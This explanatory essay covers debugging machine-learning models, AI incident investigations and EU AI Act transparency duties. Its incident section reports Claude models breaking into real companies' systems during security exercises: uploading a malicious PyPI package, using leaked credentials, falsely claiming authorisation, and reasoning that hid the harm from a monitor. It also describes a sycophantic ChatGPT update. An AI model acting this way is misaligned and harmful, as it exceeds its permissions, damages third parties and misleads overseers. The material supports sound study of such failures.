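Suppose the bank buys 20 branches from a competitor, and its loan model starts rating many of the new customers as bad risks. The engineer doesn't yet know about the form that staff at the old branches filled in only for customers already in arrears. At the new branches, staff filled in the same form for every self-employed customer. She might proceed like this:

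1. She gathers errors by running the model on the competitor's old loans and picking out borrowers whom it rates as bad risks but who repaid.
2. She compares groups of borrowers and finds that most of the errors concern self-employed people.
3. She inspects the SHAP shares for those borrowers. The form has the largest share, and self-employment has a small one.
4. She forms the hypothesis that the model treats the form as a sign of arrears.
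5. She deletes the form from these files, changes nothing else and runs the model again. As a control, she restores the form and changes "self-employed" to "salaried" instead.
6. If only the first change makes much difference, she removes the form from the model's inputs, retrains the model and tests it on loans she has not used so far.

The comparison of groups wrongly pointed to self-employment. The SHAP chart pointed to the form, but didn't show what would happen to these borrowers without it. The fifth step, deleting the form, provides the proof by showing this. She needs the control because almost any change to a file may move the score a little.

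Even then, she knows only that the scores depend on the form. To learn why the form predicted arrears, she has to ask the staff at the old branches. After retraining, she should also check that the model isn't using another input, such as the number of documents on file, in place of the form.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a fault found in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one set of records, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers rejected the network as too risky to use on patients.

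Their reason came from a second, less accurate model made of readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

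The researchers were sure that the network had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they could not tell what else the network had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, because they could correct the pattern there by changing one number.

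Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, from the same family as the EBM, on records of 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 10.86 percent had died. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than boosted trees (0.849) and logistic regression (0.843). The model showed the effect of asthma as a separate graph, which an expert could delete or redraw. Other graphs showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they also got earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the old network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-based model contained no rules about them.

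In a readable model, the graph that shows asthma lowering the score is part of the calculation, so no separate experiment is needed to confirm the effect. Testing the repair is harder, because asthma patients in the old records did die less often, and a corrected model will look less accurate on those records. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. In a talk, Caruana (2022) said the original model was correct for a health insurer but needed repair before anyone used it for treatment decisions.

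### The image classifier and the source tag

Researchers call a model a "Clever Hans" if it relies on an unintended cue. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains, Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the facial expressions of the people questioning him.

The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of classifier, both trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. The researchers then used an attribution method that divides a model's output among the pixels and displays the shares as a heatmap. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the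 lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag added as text.

The researchers then cut out the tag, which greatly weakened the older model's "horse" result but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The Ferrari test is more convincing, because cutting a piece out of a picture may disturb a model for other reasons.

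Someone had to look at the right heatmap to find the tag, and few people will look through thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore wrote a program that groups similar heatmaps. For the older model's horse pictures it found four groups, two of which centred on the tag. It also exposed a fault in the network that had seemed sound. Software had added borders to make the pictures square, and around aeroplanes these borders were mostly plain blue. The network was using them to recognise aeroplanes, and its output changed strongly when the researchers made the borders differently. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 types of object by hand and missed the fault, which fits Adebayo's finding that people rarely spot cues they don't suspect.

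### The X-ray models that learned the hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way to find out what such models learn. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their more than 112,000 negative images from a single US hospital. A model could therefore do well by recognising an image's source.

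The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models and a stricter definition of a positive image, but the gap remained. Heatmaps suggested more specific possible causes. The models used the lungs, but also the edges of the image, the position of the shoulders, and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the sources.

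To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, a factor of about a million in the odds, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, a factor of nearly 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more.

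This case covers every step of the routine before the repair. The test on Spanish images revealed a problem, the heatmaps suggested where to look, and the swaps confirmed one cause. A test at a new hospital alone would not have been enough, because some false cues, such as the patient's position, also work there. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease.

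They recommended collecting better data, and a later study partly supports this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The study's tests for those two cues would not have detected a marker that revealed the diagnosis. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, such false cues were a major reason a review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models.

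### What a trace records

Language models need a different kind of evidence, because an answer may depend on instructions, documents and software that the user never sees. Suppose the bank's chatbot tells a refused applicant that she may reapply after three months, when the rule is six. The engineer would start with the trace, a record of everything that happened between her question and the answer. A full trace contains:

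- the bank's standing instructions to the model and the applicant's messages
- the passages that the system retrieved from the bank's documents
- each tool call, meaning each request the model made to other software, and the result
- the model's stated reasoning, if the supplier provides it
- the final answer, with the time and the version of the model

The engineer looks for the first entry that is wrong. If the system retrieved last year's rules, the model repeated an outdated document, and the bank should replace that document. If the retrieved passage said six months, the problem is in the model or its instructions. Either way, she can test her diagnosis by correcting the suspect entry and rerunning the conversation from that point several times. This repeats the fifth step of the routine, with a passage of text in place of the form.

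A trace accurately records the input and output of each step, but it doesn't show why the model produced that output. It is also far more detailed than the minimal log that might satisfy the AI Act. Companies restrict who may read traces because they contain customers' private conversations.

### Faults that users noticed first

In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. It did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company finished the release on a Friday, saw from user feedback and other early signals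 by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Restoring the old version ended the problem but did not establish its cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without each change to see which mattered.

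Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the degraded answers that Claude users reported in August and September 2025 to three faults in the software that runs the model. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration. Explaining the model's reasons would not have helped, because the faults were in this software rather than in what the model had learned.

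Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The third fault was especially hard to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. User reports helped isolate the problems. For the third fault, the engineers also wrote a small program that reproduced the error outside the model.

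Users were again decisive in spring 2026, when they complained that Claude Code, a programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three product changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its previous choices. The company had also instructed the model to keep answers short. Engineers removed lines from the instructions and retested, a method called ablation, and found that this instruction had lowered performance on one test by 3 percent. Weeks of earlier testing had not revealed any decline.

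In these accounts, the useful tools were complaints, reproducible examples, and controlled changes. None of the accounts describes finding the fault through feature attribution or inspection of the network.

### Replaying an incident

The most detailed published investigation of this kind is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database.

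A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures. The models had regularly written in their reasoning that the internet they saw was simulated, and Anthropic took this to be what they believed. In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion, saying it should not have relied only on the models' own statements.

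The researchers had also tested those statements. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written this in its reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions. The researchers then added signs to the transcript that the internet was real, and replayed it from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent without the added signs, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unmistakable statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

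For Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, the edits gave a clearer answer.

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added a registration record of a long-established business | 67% |
| Added a notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

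In the replays, more evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a sign that the attack was unauthorised did. These results are much better evidence than the model's own account, which changed with the questions. The model first said in 75 percent of replies that it had authorisation, but when the researchers asked who had granted it, the model conceded in every case that it had none. The replays also have limits, because they start partway through and the model may simply continue what it was already doing.

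Anthropic nevertheless says that in practice it trusts the models' reasoning and answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is an odd preference after the July mistake. Replays can also mislead, but they let researchers vary the suspected cause and compare the results.

### What inspection of the network added

Anthropic also examines the internals of its models before releasing them. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it searched for internal features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of the system card. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how researchers looked for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed those signals to see whether its behaviour changed. This check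 is important because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass the other assessments.

Such methods did not predict how severely Mythos 5 would misbehave. At launch, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model. The system card mentioned that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, but the company later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the PyPI incident.

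After the incidents, Anthropic used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions in plain language. Mythos 5 had referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19 percent) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. In 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4 percent), the descriptions suggested that the model was rationalising, for instance by "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing a justification at those points, so the tool may only have described the text. The tool can also produce false descriptions. Anthropic called the results weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own.

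The company found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but additional training on tasks where the right response is to stop reduced it. The company concluded that leaving some of this training out of Mythos 5 had been a mistake. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 percent for two newer models. This retest is encouraging but imperfect, because the newer models did harm only after correctly saying that the environment was fake.

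### Monitoring systems in use

Developers also use software to check traces for problems. After the incidents, Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the old transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have missed the problem if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. Developers would therefore benefit from running such monitors both with and without the reasoning.

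OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a new model in 2026 after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. The company added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI says that improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. Such tests cover only failures that somebody has already seen, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

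### Who learns about a fault

Published cases are a biased sample. An engineer who finds nothing in heatmaps has little to publish, so nobody can calculate from these reports how often the tools work. In two of the three older cases, researchers demonstrated the tools on models they had trained themselves. Companies investigate their own products and choose how much to reveal. The programmer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's first account of the sycophancy problem as "relatively thin", but he welcomed the second as similar to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the Claude incidents.

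The people affected by a fault usually learn much less about it than the engineers do. Anthropic notified the organisations whose systems its models had entered, but those organisations were few and easy to identify. Someone who quit a job in April 2025 because ChatGPT praised the idea can read OpenAI's account of the training signals, but it doesn't cover what happened in that person's conversation.

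At the bank, removing the form from the model helps only future applicants. A self-employed woman whom the old model refused can ask for an explanation under the GDPR, but has no particular reason to if she never hears about the repair. The bank still has her file and could run it through the repaired model, then write to her if the result changes.

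## What the Act makes companies publish, and what they publish

The bank's chatbot gave a refused applicant the wrong waiting period for reapplying, three months instead of six. It answers questions and plays no part in deciding who gets a loan, so it is probably not a high-risk system, and the high-risk rules on technical files, logs and instructions would not apply. Article 50 of the AI Act still applies, because it covers systems that talk to people or generate content, whatever their risk class. Article 53 covers the general-purpose model the bank built the chatbot on.

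### Telling people that they face an AI system

Article 50 contains four duties. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding.

| Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that interacts with people | Make sure people know that they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
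| Provider of a system that generates images, sound, video or text | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin | Help with standard editing, or changes that do not substantially alter the user's material |
| Deployer of a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to it | Lawful use against crime |
| Deployer that makes deepfakes, or publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Disclose that the content is artificial | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

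The bank built its chatbot in-house, so it is the provider and has to tell customers clearly that they are talking to an AI, at the latest when they first use it. A line at the top of the window, such as "You are chatting with an AI assistant", would probably be enough.

A deepfake is an AI-generated or manipulated image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A firm outside the EU that uses AI to put a celebrity into an advertisement for EU viewers must label the advertisement. The duty does not apply to a company that orders an advertisement from an agency without controlling whether or how the agency uses AI, to online platforms that only pass on other people's content, or to private individuals acting for personal reasons. For art and satire, the disclosure may be less intrusive.

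The exception for text is broad. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article about pension reform without a label if an editor has reviewed it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility. In the terms Floridi and colleagues used for explicability, the legislators accepted accountability in place of information about how the article was produced.

### Marking what a machine wrote

Text is the hardest output to mark, because it has no pixels or sound waves in which to hide a signal, and copying it removes any label attached to the file. A method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 puts the mark into the choice of words. Before the model writes each word, the software uses a secret key to sort the vocabulary into two halves, and then makes the model slightly favour words from the "green" half. A detector with the key counts the green words. For a text of n words, g of them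 green, it calculates

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

The z-score measures how far the count of green words exceeds what chance would produce. A letter of 200 words with 130 green ones has a z of 4.2, and unmarked text would contain at least that many less than once in 50,000 times. But the chatbot's answer about reapplying may be only 20 words long. If 13 of them are green, the same proportion, z is only 1.3, and unmarked text would contain at least 13 green words about 13 percent of the time. A detector could not reliably identify such a short answer as AI-generated.

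A voluntary code of practice gives companies practical guidance on marking and labelling. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). However, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the law firm Orrick notes in its *EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission has also proposed "AI-generated" icons for visible labels.

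More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI combines content credentials, a record of origin attached to a file, with SynthID, a watermark in the content itself. By August 2026 OpenAI had extended this system to sound and planned to add other formats, including text, as standards matured. The system did not yet cover text, the format that matters most to chatbot users because chatbots mostly produce it. The extra time for generators already on the market ended on 2 December 2026.

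### What model makers must write down, and for whom

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties that the article places on the provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build the model into their own systems, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

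The technical documentation covers how the provider designed, trained and tested the model, where the training data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training took. The provider has to show it only if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. Authorities that receive it must keep it confidential.

The bank receives a shorter set of information as a downstream provider, meaning a firm that builds a system on somebody else's model. *Annex XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the inputs it accepts, and the technical means needed to integrate it. This information helps the bank build a working chatbot, but Article 53 doesn't require the bank to pass any of it on to customers.

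The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, helps providers meet these duties. Its transparency chapter contains a form that specifies whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream firms. No item is for the public, although the code encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of the form. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both had to show in another way that their documentation was adequate.

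Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. Under the code, they send the AI Office a report on each such model. They publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Makers of models released under free and open-source licences are exempt from the first two tasks unless the models pose systemic risk. They must still publish a training-data summary, so studies of these summaries include small research teams as well as the largest companies.

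### What the chatbot's user learns

For the woman who asked when she could reapply, the duties add up to very little.

| Duty | Who provides the information | What she receives |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI, Article 50(1) | The bank | A line saying that she is talking to AI |
| Marking, Article 50(2) | The bank | A hidden mark that software may detect |
| Labels for deepfakes and public-interest text, Article 50(4) | Whoever publishes the content | Nothing, because the answer is a private message |
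| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | The model's maker, to the AI Office | Nothing |
| Information for downstream firms, Article 53(1)(b) | The model's maker, to the bank | Nothing |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | The model's maker | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| Training-data summary, Article 53(1)(d) | The model's maker, to everyone | Broad categories of training data |

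None of this explains why the chatbot said "three months". The system may have retrieved an outdated document, which the bank's engineer could see in the trace, but neither article obliges the bank to show her the trace. The right to an explanation in Article 86 doesn't help either, because the chatbot gave her wrong information and did not contribute to a decision about her.

The two articles have other aims. The Commission justifies Article 50 by the risks of deception, impersonation and fraud. The notice does give her a reason to check the answer with staff, which she might not have done if she had thought a person was writing.

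### How much the training-data summaries reveal

The public summary is the only Article 53 document that everyone is entitled to read. Its main purpose is to help people enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* lists copyright holders first, then people whose personal data a company may have used.

Providers must use the Commission's template, which covers public datasets, licensed data, websites the provider crawled (copied automatically), users' data and synthetic data. They have to report amounts only in broad ranges. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion (Maynard, *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*). The largest amount in the middle range is 10,000 times the smallest. SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion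 parameters, falls in the top range, as does OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Open Future, an advocacy group that had proposed its own template, wanted precise figures and criticised these ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

The answers about whether models were trained on users' data are more informative. According to Maynard, OpenAI answered yes for GPT-5.5 and listed products such as ChatGPT and Codex as sources. Meta also answered yes for Muse Spark, while the makers of three open models answered no. Nobody outside the companies checks these answers before publication.

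*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 checks of whether a summary is clear, complete, easy to find and useful to somebody with rights to enforce. By 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish began, the researchers had found only five summaries. Four passed, and the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none.

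That changed around the time enforcement began. Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab, counted 39 summaries on 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December it had found 80 and graded 64 of them (*GPAI Training Transparency*, its online tracker). The table shows some providers' grades.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
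|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

Only 11 of the 64 summaries got a B+ or better for usefulness, and most of those came from small or openly documented projects. The group also listed 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, that seemed to need a summary but for which it could find none. This list is preliminary because one summary may lawfully cover several closely related models.

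The grades reflect the researchers' own standard, and the AI Office may accept less, but some of the gaps are matters of fact. In August, the group found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. Most providers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. A publisher therefore could not look up whether its pages were in the training data. Some wording was also too vague to check, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content.

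Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles, and the Hungarian court referred questions to the CJEU, including some about the model's training. In November 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the Court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on those articles. Publishers will often struggle to find evidence that a model was trained on their articles if the summaries don't name the websites the training data came from.

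### Scoring the developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than training data. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, with one point for each yes. The questions cover how the company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. One is whether the company discloses the wages it pays data labelers. The score measures openness rather than good conduct, so a company that discloses very low wages gets the same point as one that discloses good wages.

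| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

Much of the improvement in 2024 came from a change in the scoring process. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) instead asked developers to submit reports. On average, each developer released previously unpublished information on about 17 questions. Evidently, companies can disclose more than they usually do when somebody asks them and publishes the result.

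The 18-point fall in 2025 overstates how much less companies disclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concluded that transparency had deteriorated, but it also introduced new questions and raised the standard for some of the old ones. Four of the companies were new to the Index, including xAI and Midjourney, which came last (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). A better sign of a real decline is that Meta, which had the highest score in 2023, came last in 2025 among the six companies scored in all three editions. Harder questions do not explain this, because all six companies faced them.

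Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports for the 2025 edition. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) notes that the researchers compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. A company that doesn't take part may lose points for missing information it would have been willing to give.

The subjects that companies disclose least about have changed little. In 2024, developers disclosed least about the copyright status of their data, access to the data, the people who labelled it, and the effects of their models on society. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found the least disclosure about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of models after release. Information about effects matters most to people outside the industry, and testing before release cannot provide it. The Partnership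 on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined 13 organisations and also found uneven progress in documenting these effects.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial company can answer nearly all the questions. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers and auditors ask for such information, so it may gain more from openness than a company with a popular consumer chatbot. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large developers in the middle of the ranking want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to aim for the top.

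### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. The longer system cards that developers now publish with their most advanced models also report safety tests. The AI Act doesn't require either document to be public, so a company that publishes one largely decides what goes into it.

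Liang and colleagues, whose work Blankvoort and colleagues cite, analysed 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models. Only 44.2 percent of the models had a card, and the cards varied widely in structure and content. The cards most often lacked sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. This shows that many people skip a voluntary format, or complete only part of it, when nobody checks. Hobbyists and students upload many of these models, however, so the figure is weak evidence about large companies.

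Large developers publish longer cards, but these are uneven too. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, published before the companies adopted the Commission's template, criticised how little they had disclosed about the training data for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's models. In the card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google named only broad categories, such as data that it "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations". The same companies may devote many pages to tests for dangerous abilities, so a reader can learn a good deal about how a model behaved in the developer's tests but almost nothing about its training data.

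Another weakness of system cards is that the company chooses the tests and writes up the results. The card for Mythos 5, for instance, contained no warning of anything as severe as the PyPI incident. Outside evaluators with access to the company's data can correct for this if the company lets them publish.

In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR saw internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. That is still better than having only Anthropic's word, because METR could say publicly that it had found the redacted parts the most informative.

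### Why companies hold back

Companies used to publish more about their training data. OpenAI described the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's, according to Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024). OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave competition and safety as the reasons for withholding details. By the time legislators had finished the AI Act, training data was among the industry's most closely guarded secrets, according to Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024).

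Companies have a real competitive reason to withhold details about their training data. A company may spend years learning which mixture of data produces a good model, and a rival could copy a published mixture in weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept their first filings under California's disclosure law general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). But the EU template's broad ranges already conceal the proportions in the mixture. A list of crawled websites would reveal much less than the mixture would, although a rival might still discover a source it had overlooked.

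Security is a good reason to withhold information that would help attackers, such as a full account of how a company protects its model from theft or of the prompts that defeat its safeguards. It is a poor reason to withhold the names of the news sites the company copied, since attackers would gain nothing from them. Anthropic's reason for the redactions in METR's report combines security with competition. If the information sped up rivals, Anthropic could lose its lead, and systems that nobody yet knows how to control could arrive sooner, but outsiders can't tell which concern mattered more.

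Companies also have reason to fear that a published list of sources could become evidence in copyright suits, though they seldom cite this publicly. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly copying users' comments to train Claude. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that developers became secretive partly to avoid liability. Fear of lawsuits is not a valid argument against disclosure under Article 53, because legislators required the summary partly so that copyright holders could enforce their rights.

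The critics also reply that small teams have published good summaries, so well-funded laboratories should be able to do the same. This shows that the work is affordable. It is weaker evidence about how much a company would lose by revealing its secrets, because a team that trains on public datasets and releases its model for free has few to reveal.

Some companies would rather show sensitive information to authorities in private than publish it. Partnership on AI objects that private disclosure cannot replace public transparency, since it does not give the public grounds for trust. The objection is strongest for facts that people need to act for themselves, such as whether a company copied their website. For details of security measures, showing everything to a competent authority may protect people better than publishing a document with the important parts blacked out.

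### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with technical discussions and may use these powers if discussions are not enough.

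The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the recipients included developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions. Some makers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security, outside evaluators and monitoring after release. A company that doesn't reply can expect a second request and then a fine.

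The companies' answers are confidential, so the public will see the effect of the requests only if missing summaries appear or existing ones improve. The number of summaries the AI Accountability Lab had found doubled between August and early December. The requests cannot account for all of the growth, since some came from newly released models and some from Microsoft's belated summaries for old models such as Phi-1.

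The Commission sharpened its tone after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent both companies information requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient.

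Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8), in the text published by Osborne Clarke, exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". A company could argue that its agents were in a laboratory exercise. The Commission could reply that the exercise reached real companies' systems, or that the model was already on sale. An accidental escape does not obviously count as testing in real-world conditions, so the answer may depend on which version of a model was involved and whether customers in the EU could already use it.

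The AI Office also has limited staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers took effect, or about one for each company that received a request. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream firms. The bank could use the channel for downstream firms if the maker of its chatbot's model withheld the information that Article 53 requires.

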